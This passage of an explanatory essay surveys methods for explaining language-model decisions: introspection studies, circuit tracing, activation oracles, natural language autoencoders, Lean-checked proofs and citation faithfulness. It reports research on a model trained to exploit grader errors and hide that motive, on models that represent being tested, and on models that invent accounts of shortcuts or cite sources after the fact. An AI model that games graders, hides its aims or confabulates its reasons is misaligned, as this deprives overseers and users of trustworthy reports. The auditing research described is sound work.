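| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

In every model family, models' own explanations were better than substitutes written by other models, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves. The advantage was small, since explanations from other models that had seen only the question and the answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

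*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that a report about an internal state must depend on something nobody could work out from the input alone. The second is that the model must represent something about its own states and not merely use them. For example, a program that classifies film reviews uses its internal states, but nobody would say it observes them.

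Singh and colleagues accept that some experiments meet the first condition. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior, and each did so better than another model that had the same information. But a model can do this without inspecting its internal states, by running through the same computation again, as a person might answer "What would you order?" by imagining the menu. That would be enough to answer a "what if" question from the loan applicant, although the lender could get a more reliable answer by rerunning the model on an altered application.

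Other experiments fail the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues gave the model Llama 3.1 8B sentences about actions, some of them wrongful, and sorted the sentences into two groups by a number calculated from its activations. After seeing some labeled examples, the model could predict which group a new sentence belonged to, which looked like knowledge of its own activations. Singh and colleagues suspected that it was just sorting right actions from wrong ones. When they shuffled the moral labels before choosing which number to calculate, the groups still reflected a property of the activations, but one that no longer matched the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always guessing the more common group.

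They found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts what a model has learned, for instance by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict which of three groups its internal balance between the two beliefs fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time about one belief and 54 percent about the other. A simple classifier got 50 and 55 percent using only the initial representations of two names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome".

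### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey's 2025 experiment at Anthropic satisfies the privileged-access condition by design. Researchers can find a list of numbers that represents a concept inside a language model and add it to the activations while the model runs, a technique called steering. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their "minds" on some trials, then asked what they detected. The text was the same with or without an injection, so the models couldn't use it to work out whether one had occurred. They reported an injection in some of the trials that contained one, and rarely in those that didn't.

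Singh and colleagues question what the models had noticed. When every trial is either normal or injected, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. This makes the model's state unusual without anyone tampering with its activations. They used models with public weights because the Claude models that Lindsey tested weren't available to them.

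Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's result on the original two kinds of trial, but they also reported an injection in many trials where only the prompt had changed. Singh and colleagues then offered three possible replies: a change to the text, a change to the activations, or neither. Llama performed near chance and chose a change to the activations too often. Qwen3-32B mostly answered "neither", and it too failed to distinguish changes to the text from changes to the activations.

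These results don't rule out introspection in language models, and Singh and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Claude may differ from the models they tested, and training might teach a model to separate the two cases. But noticing that something is unusual would be of limited use for explanation. The applicant wants to know which facts led to the refusal, and a model could detect something unusual in its own state without being able to identify the source.

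### Training a model to describe itself

To train a model to report accurately on itself, researchers need cases where they know the correct answer. They can create these cases by training the model to behave in a way they have chosen. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, then asked the models how much weight they gave to each. In a loan setting, this would be like training a model to count debt three times as heavily as income, without ever stating the ratio in words, and then asking for the ratio. The models reported their weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense or the question.

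This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a plausible explanation of an ordinary decision. But as Singh and colleagues note, the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it. The difference matters when someone asks about a single case, because a lender's model could correctly report that it usually gives debt the most weight even if it refused this applicant because of her address.

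Mayne and colleagues cite several studies, including Plunkett's and Binder's, showing that extra training can make models report internal information more accurately, and they suggest the improvement might carry over to explanations in general. They also found signs, across successive versions of the open model Olmo 3, that its explanations became more faithful during the later stages of training. Earlier attempts were less successful. Barez and colleagues report that when Tanneru and colleagues tried to steer models toward faithful reasoning, the models often went back to plausible but inaccurate explanations on complex problems.

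A model that has learned to describe weights that researchers planted may still be wrong about reasons it acquired in ordinary training, where nobody has the correct answers to check its reports against. Singh and colleagues therefore want researchers to combine models' reports with evidence about the mechanism that produced them. People often misreport their own reasons, and psychologists who study introspection have to infer the mechanism from behavior, but researchers can record every activation in a language model.

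## Answers read from a model's internal activity

At every layer, a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or word fragment). Researchers get explanations from activations in two main ways. They can trace how some activations led to others and finally to the output, or they can train a second language model to describe activations in words.

### Features and a substitute model

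Single neurons are poor starting points for tracing because they typically respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a single concept, such as Texas.

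Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how a team at Anthropic finds features and the connections between them. A transformer contains attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. The team trains a large set of artificial features to imitate the MLPs. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the imitation of that layer's MLP and all later ones. Training minimizes

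Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

y is an MLP's output, ŷ is the features' approximation of it, and the sum covers all the layers. The penalty keeps only about a hundred features active for any one token, so a person has fewer to examine. The team trained up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training doesn't name the features, so researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

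Replacing the MLPs with the features produces a substitute model. For a small 18-layer transformer, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original in about half of a set of test cases that excluded easy predictions. To study one prompt, the researchers add whatever the features failed to reproduce and copy the original's attention patterns. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, but it may compute that output in different steps.

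The researchers draw these steps as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. An arrow from one feature to another has a weight equal to the first feature's activity times the strength of the connection, and the weights of the arrows leading into a feature add up to its total input. Since even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, an algorithm removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behavior the graph explains by about a fifth. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

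### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model identifies the state and then its capital, while also using a memorized shortcut from Dallas to "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

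Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. They used a similar sentence about Oakland to find features for California. When they ran the Dallas sentence again with the Texas features suppressed and the California ones activated, Claude answered "Sacramento". That answer would be hard to explain if the middle step did not represent the state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude complete the sentence with something else. The researchers had labeled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

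The same method can explain why a model asks a question, as MYCIN's WHY command did. One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. Claude had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and promoted the answer. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude's most likely choice became decreased appetite, a symptom of bile duct and gallbladder disorders, which it had also represented internally. MYCIN could display a rule that a person had written, whereas the researchers had to find the intermediate diagnosis and then show that the question depended on it.

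### How Claude added 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. In the attribution graph, one path estimates the size of the result. Its features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 lead to "the sum is near 92". A parallel path computes the last digit. Its features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 lead to "the sum ends in 5". Combining the two results gives 95.

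Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Claude's account is partly right, because one path looks up 6 + 9. But it omits the rough estimate and describes carrying the 1, which is not the method the researchers found.

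The researchers suggest that Claude's explanation of addition doesn't match how it adds because it learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's descriptions of their own methods in its training text. It learned to add through weight adjustments that improved its predictions, which didn't require it to use the textbook method.

The graph also led the researchers to a discovery they could not have made from Claude's account. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in texts where nobody had asked for a sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year of publication. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

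### What tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. Even the successful graphs capture only a small part of the model's computation. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words. A loan application with bank statements would be far longer.

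The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. They can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds the missing attention computations and describes the result as a significant improvement, though many questions about attention remain open.

Reliance on a substitute is harder to remove. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare it to biologists' use of model organisms, where conclusions about one organism rest on its similarity to another. They still regard the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for testing an explanation, because the original model gave the answer "Sacramento". But the features the researchers changed came from the substitute.

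A label alone is weak evidence of what a feature does. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied the small language model GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Some features responded strongly to one name and hardly at all to others. Removing such a feature weakened the model's preference for that name, but the model still chose correctly in 98 percent of cases when fifteen of them were removed at once.

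Suppose a language model refuses the loan applicant and she asks whether her street address counted against her. If a researcher found a path from address features to the refusal and confirmed it by suppressing those features, that would be good evidence that her address mattered. Failing to find such a path would not rule out her address, because its influence might lie in the attention patterns, in a correction or in a part of the graph that the algorithm removed.

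### Asking questions about activations

A faster method is to use a decoder, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and produces text about them. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and trained a model to do it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider range of tasks to see whether they could answer kinds of questions that were not in their training data.

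An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, which then receives extra training. It works as follows:

1. The researcher runs the original model on a text and records activations from one of its layers.
2. The researcher writes a prompt for the oracle with a placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question in ordinary English.
3. After an early layer of the oracle, software adds each recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder.
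4. The oracle processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

The third step uses the formula

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the added activation always has the same length as the one already there. This lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, or differences between two activations, without being adjusted for each kind.

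Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks. The first was to answer questions about hidden instructions given to the model under study, such as an instruction to write formally. The second was to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The third was to predict the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. The third task needs no human labels, so any collection of text can supply more examples.

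They then tested the oracles on models that had learned secrets or new knowledge through extra training. The text given to these models did not contain the answer, and the oracles had never been trained on activations from a model altered in this way.

| What the oracle had to find | Correct answers (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model hinted at but never used | 21 | 4, best earlier method using internal activity |
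| A coded instruction that the model followed but did not reveal | 59 | 52, best earlier method using internal activity |
| A fact about a fictional person, such as a favorite food | About 14 | About 5, the same decoder before training |

The last row covers open models; an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35 percent. These results show that an oracle can answer some questions unlike those in its training, but a user should expect many wrong answers. When asked directly, the open models correctly answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions about the fictional people, so an oracle is most useful when a model won't or can't report what it represents. Even with secrets, having the model complete a sentence beginning "The secret is" worked better than an oracle on one of three tests.

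The oracles usually answer even when they have little evidence, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty. They can base a guess on the question itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained similar oracles with a simpler method and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by 10 percent in either direction. One oracle, asked to explain a response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated description of how users choose memorable brand names. If an applicant asks an oracle whether her address counted against her, her question introduces that idea, so a "yes" is weaker evidence than it appears.

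### Choosing the concepts before seeing the question

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, limit what the answering model can see. Their system, built at the research organization Transluce, has an encoder that turns the activations into a short list of concepts and a decoder that answers questions from that list alone. The encoder computes

a′ = W₂ × TopK(W₁a + b)

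W₁a + b gives a score for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ converts the remaining scores into input for the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer. An auditor can look up which concepts were active, much as a loan officer can inspect the concept layer of a concept bottleneck model.

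Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers split passages of web text into three short segments. The model under study reads the first two, the encoder receives the model's activations from the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. The encoder and decoder are trained together, and this stage needs no labels beyond the text itself. In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what the model has assumed about a user, such as whether the person is married. The researchers trained the decoder on 78 such attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age, where it did about as well as a LatentQA decoder given the full activations.

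Harder tests involved behavior absent from the question-answering data. In one, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for a large prime number and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked the model whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a method, such as "a special trick I've learned to quickly compute prime numbers". The decoder revealed the hint more often than the model did, but the decoder did best when the researchers removed the limit on concepts and gave it the full activations.

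The limit also reduced the decoder's performance on some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful information. The researchers asked the decoder what the model was thinking about and checked whether the reply mentioned the harmful action. With 16 concepts per token, the decoder succeeded about half the time on jailbreaks disguised as a dream, while every other method stayed below 30 percent. But for another type of jailbreak, removing the limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate. An auditor who wants answers that come from a list of concepts may therefore have to accept lower accuracy.

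The concept list can support a surprising answer, but sometimes only weakly. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety. When researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. But the same description mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may have been active for some other reason. Nobody showed that suppressing it would change the refusals.

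The evidence is better for an arithmetic mistake, where an intervention supports the decoder's explanation. Llama often ranks 9.11 as larger than 9.9. About 30 percent of the decoder's outputs described the model as considering times and dates, and date-related concepts were among the most active in more than 90 percent of cases. Researchers had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error.

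### A description that must rebuild the activation

Both kinds of decoder learn partly from questions with known answers, but researchers seldom know what an activation represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for such answers with the natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to compute the original activation from it. Training minimizes the average squared error

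L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary adjustment of its weights to reduce this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

To report the quality of the reconstruction, the researchers use the share of variance recovered:

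1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the squared distance is 1.0 between activations and their average, and 0.3 between activations and their reconstructions, the score is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

The error formula doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer on hypothetical summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model would be processing at the end of a passage. During later training, they penalized the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. These two measures make the descriptions fluent, so their fluency is not evidence that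 they are true.

### From rabbit to mouse

Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the line. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model had features for "rabbit" active at the line break, and it went on to end the second line with that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 with an NLA. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested a plan. To check, they edited the description:

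1. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They had the reconstructor turn both the original and the edited description into activations.
3. They subtracted the first activation from the second to get a direction, Δ.
4. They added Δ, suitably scaled, to the model's own activation at the line break and let it write the next line.

The edit worked about half the time. When it was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. Some of the new lines made little sense, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The description therefore captured something that influenced the rhyme, but the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan.

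The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always chose an even one. They then edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty and added the resulting direction to the activations. The model chose odd numbers more often, although the edit had not named any number. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear in the public version of the model.

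### Answers nobody asked for

An NLA takes no question, so it can reveal things a user wouldn't think to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. In one case, the NLA's descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

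The NLA's training text also didn't need to include the facts the NLA was meant to uncover. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in the program that graded its answers and to hide that motive. The model learned about these errors from invented documents, none of which appeared in the text used to train the NLA. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor with an NLA identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without an NLA or access to the training data, it succeeded in less than 3 percent of attempts, even with other tools for examining activations. However, the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights may have contained some knowledge of the documents.

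If a user has a question, another language model can search the descriptions for an answer, but they may not contain one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the verbalizer further training to answer questions directly, which worked better than training an ordinary copy of Opus 4.6 to do so. But a simpler method, which first taught the decoder to reproduce the words before an activation, often worked about as well and needed less computation.

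Running an NLA takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. Each NLA also reads only one layer. In the test with the hidden motive, descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer included some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

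### Invented details

Confabulation is a fluent but false account of one's own reasons or states, given without intent to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use the word for a verbalizer's false claims about the text the model was reading. For example, the verbalizer's description of the rhyme quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt.

They measured such errors by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from descriptions and compare them with the text. Broad claims were right more often than specific ones. For example, a verbalizer might correctly identify the subject of a passage about Korean historical records but name a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for recurring themes. False claims remained common, and further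 training did not make them rarer even as reconstruction improved.

The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the results varied too much for the reconstructor to be a reliable check on any single claim. These tests covered only claims about the text, which anyone can check against the original, so they don't measure how often a verbalizer is wrong about what the model is planning or believes.

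### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction can't establish whether a description is faithful, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to pick out the right activation, not a true account of what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to identify the activation, deleting the second would not affect the score. A false second claim could also score as well as a true one if it led the reconstructor to a similar list of numbers.

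An intervention like the one with Dallas and California could distinguish these cases. If the activation makes the model soften bad news, suppressing it should make the model blunter, whereas a description that only identifies the activation gives no reason to expect this.

The successful edits don't fully answer the objection. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" shows that a word in the description can make the reconstructor produce an activation that affects the rhyme. But the evidence for that effect came from running the model, not from the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld also point out that the direction made by changing "reward" to "penalty" might act on the model much as a written instruction would. The experiment shows that the activation influences which number the model chooses, but not that the activation is a belief about rewards.

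The developers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, present the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and don't treat reconstruction as proof. They check their main examples by other means, such as searching the training data in the case of the Russian replies. In another case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although the researchers had rigged a calculating tool to return 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph confirmed this and showed that the model relied more on its own answer than on the tool's.

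Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where people most want to use NLAs, such as when a model may be hiding its aims. Their main example is whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that descriptions indicated this suspicion in 26 percent of cases on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. The descriptions mentioned tests less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They mentioned tests more often when the researchers steered the model toward activations associated with being tested, and less often when they steered it away.

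These results make it unlikely that the verbalizer generated the suspicion at random. But Šekrst and Geld argue that an activation representing artificial wording or the usual format of a test would have changed in the same way. This seems right, so the percentages support the claim that the model represents something that distinguishes tests from real use, but not yet the claim that it believes it is being tested.

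### Proposed repairs

Šekrst and Geld want published descriptions to separate claims that identify an activation from claims about what it does. Reconstruction could count as evidence for the first kind, but the second would remain hypotheses until someone had tested them on the model. They suggest testing them with the developers' own editing method, in which an auditor would change one claim and see whether the reconstruction changed. If it didn't, the reconstruction score would not support that claim. If it did, the auditor could add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether its behavior changed as the claim predicted. They also want developers to report how often the checkable claims are false, and to assume that the others are false at least as often.

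Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, carried out the first part of such an audit on a publicly released NLA for the model Qwen 2.5 7B. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true figure is probably higher, because the test also missed information that Dingeto knew the activations contained. Still, paraphrasing had little effect on the reconstructions, while hiding the content words made them much worse, which suggests that the score mostly reflects the general subject of a passage.

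In small artificial tasks where the right description was known exactly, Dingeto found that an NLA could also score well if its verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which false words reliably conveyed information about the activation. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer, most of the benefit of the false words disappeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. They found little evidence of codes, because the reconstructions got only slightly worse. But a false statement used as a code might survive a faithful translation, so a separately trained reconstructor would be a useful further check.

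Dingeto's proposed repair, decodability supervision, changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. During training, small added components try to predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to make those facts easy to read. The training objective is

language-modeling error + w × error in predicting the chosen facts

where w sets how much weight the second goal receives. A separate simple classifier, called a probe, can then read the facts directly from the activations and check what the verbalizer claims.

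After this training, new verbalizers almost always described the chosen facts correctly in the artificial tasks, and the private codes disappeared. The improvement was smaller on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. About 44 percent of the words that a verbalizer listed as present in the text were actually there, compared with 6 percent without the training. The probe was more reliable, ranking a true claim above a false one about 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a probe on the ordinary model.

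Developers have to choose the facts in advance and include this training while they build the model. For words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than one on the ordinary model. A lender could make "high debt" easy to read but leave out the applicant's address, which she might later ask about. Even for a chosen fact, the probe shows only that the model stores it. When Dingeto changed the stored facts, the model's behavior hardly changed. So even if the lender had included her address, a probe could correctly report that the model represented it without showing that it affected the refusal.

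## Justifying an output without showing how it was produced

Suppose a researcher traces the loan refusal to the applicant's debt and shows that her street address played no part in it. The researcher now knows why the model refused the loan, but not whether it should have. XPLAIN could answer both questions together because people had written down the medical reasons behind each step. A trained model comes with no such reasons, so anyone who wants to justify its output has to find grounds elsewhere. Those grounds might be a proof, a cited source, a record of past success, how well the model answers challenges, or the reasons the law requires a lender to give.

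### Proofs that a computer can check

Someone who claims that 8,051 isn't a prime number can justify the claim by writing 83 × 97. Anyone can do the multiplication, and it makes no difference whether the factors came from a long search or a lucky guess. A mathematical proof can also, in principle, be checked without knowing how it was found, but expert referees can spend months on a hundred-page proof and still miss a mistake.

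Proof assistants are programs that check proofs. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). An author states a theorem in Lean's language and supplies a proof, usually as fairly short instructions that Lean expands into a complete chain of small logical steps. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows Lean's rules. If the software that expanded the instructions made a mistake, the kernel rejects the result. Users therefore have to trust the kernel but not the author, who may be a professor, a student or an AI system.

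On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. The company estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It published only ten summaries of the model's reasoning, so for most results readers have the proof but no account of how the model found it.

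About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean. OpenAI withdrew three of the others the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Human readers easily overlook a wrong sign in a long calculation, but Lean's kernel would have rejected any step that depended on it.

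### What the kernel certifies

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. Someone still has to check that this is the statement the paper claims. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. People would soon notice this error, because nobody could prove the statement. It is more dangerous for the Lean statement to be weaker than the theorem in the paper, because the kernel can then approve a correct proof of a less interesting result.

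Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean's kernel has not checked the proof of the conjecture itself. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think the check covers more than it does.

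Checking the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof spans thousands of pages. The definitions its statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena reports having met no one who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because a badly garbled definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

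The kernel is software too, so it can have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. The usual protection is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Lean now also includes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. "Consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

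In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people worried that AI agents might exploit a kernel bug to avoid the effort of finding a real proof, though Breitner hadn't seen an agent do this without being told to. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians checked it with con-leche.

### A proof that nobody understands

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published a month before OpenAI's release, presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook.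 The medallists fear that AI will produce a great many true-or-false verdicts without that process, and that ideas nobody takes up will never become part of mathematics.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. No individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, and Nguyen expects that it may also take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces. He doesn't see that as a defect.

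Both sides accept that a checked proof justifies its theorem, but they disagree about how much is missing when a proof does nothing else. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and no one will learn number theory by reading it from beginning to end. Xena's author needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores to compile it.

Even so, a formal proof lets people ask some questions its author never considered. A mathematician who wonders whether the theorem needs a certain assumption can delete the assumption and run the kernel again. If the proof still passes, the assumption was unnecessary. If it fails, the theorem may still be true without the assumption but would need a different proof.

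A lender could also use Lean to prove that its program refuses every applicant with high debt and no guarantor, as the published rule requires. A refused applicant would then have very good reason to believe that the program applied the rule correctly. But the proof would take the rule as given, so it would not address any objection she has to the rule itself.

### Citing a source

The lender might defend the rule by saying that people with high debt and no guarantor often fail to repay. No proof can establish this claim without data about borrowers. A language model can support such a claim by citing a document. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model, which writes an answer and cites the passages that are supposed to support its sentences.

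*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) separates two properties that earlier work often confused. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a passage containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have generated the answer from its training and then found a passage that matched. The reader sees the same text and citation either way. The paper calls the second case post-rationalization, and in its experiment this accounted for up to 57 percent of citations. Some systems search for sources only after they have written the answer, so none of their citations can be faithful.

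Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of those sentences into a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers see whether the sentence now cites the altered passage.

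In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still among the five passages.

The planted words attracted the citation for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the rate would have been zero, because the researchers used only passages that the sentence hadn't cited. They also tested three search agents trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The agents did no better, which isn't surprising, since an agent earned the same reward whichever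 passage it cited.

These rates come from models far smaller than the leading ones. They also don't measure the share of citations that are unfaithful. A model that ignored all five passages and answered from memory might still cite the same passage both times, and the test would not detect this.

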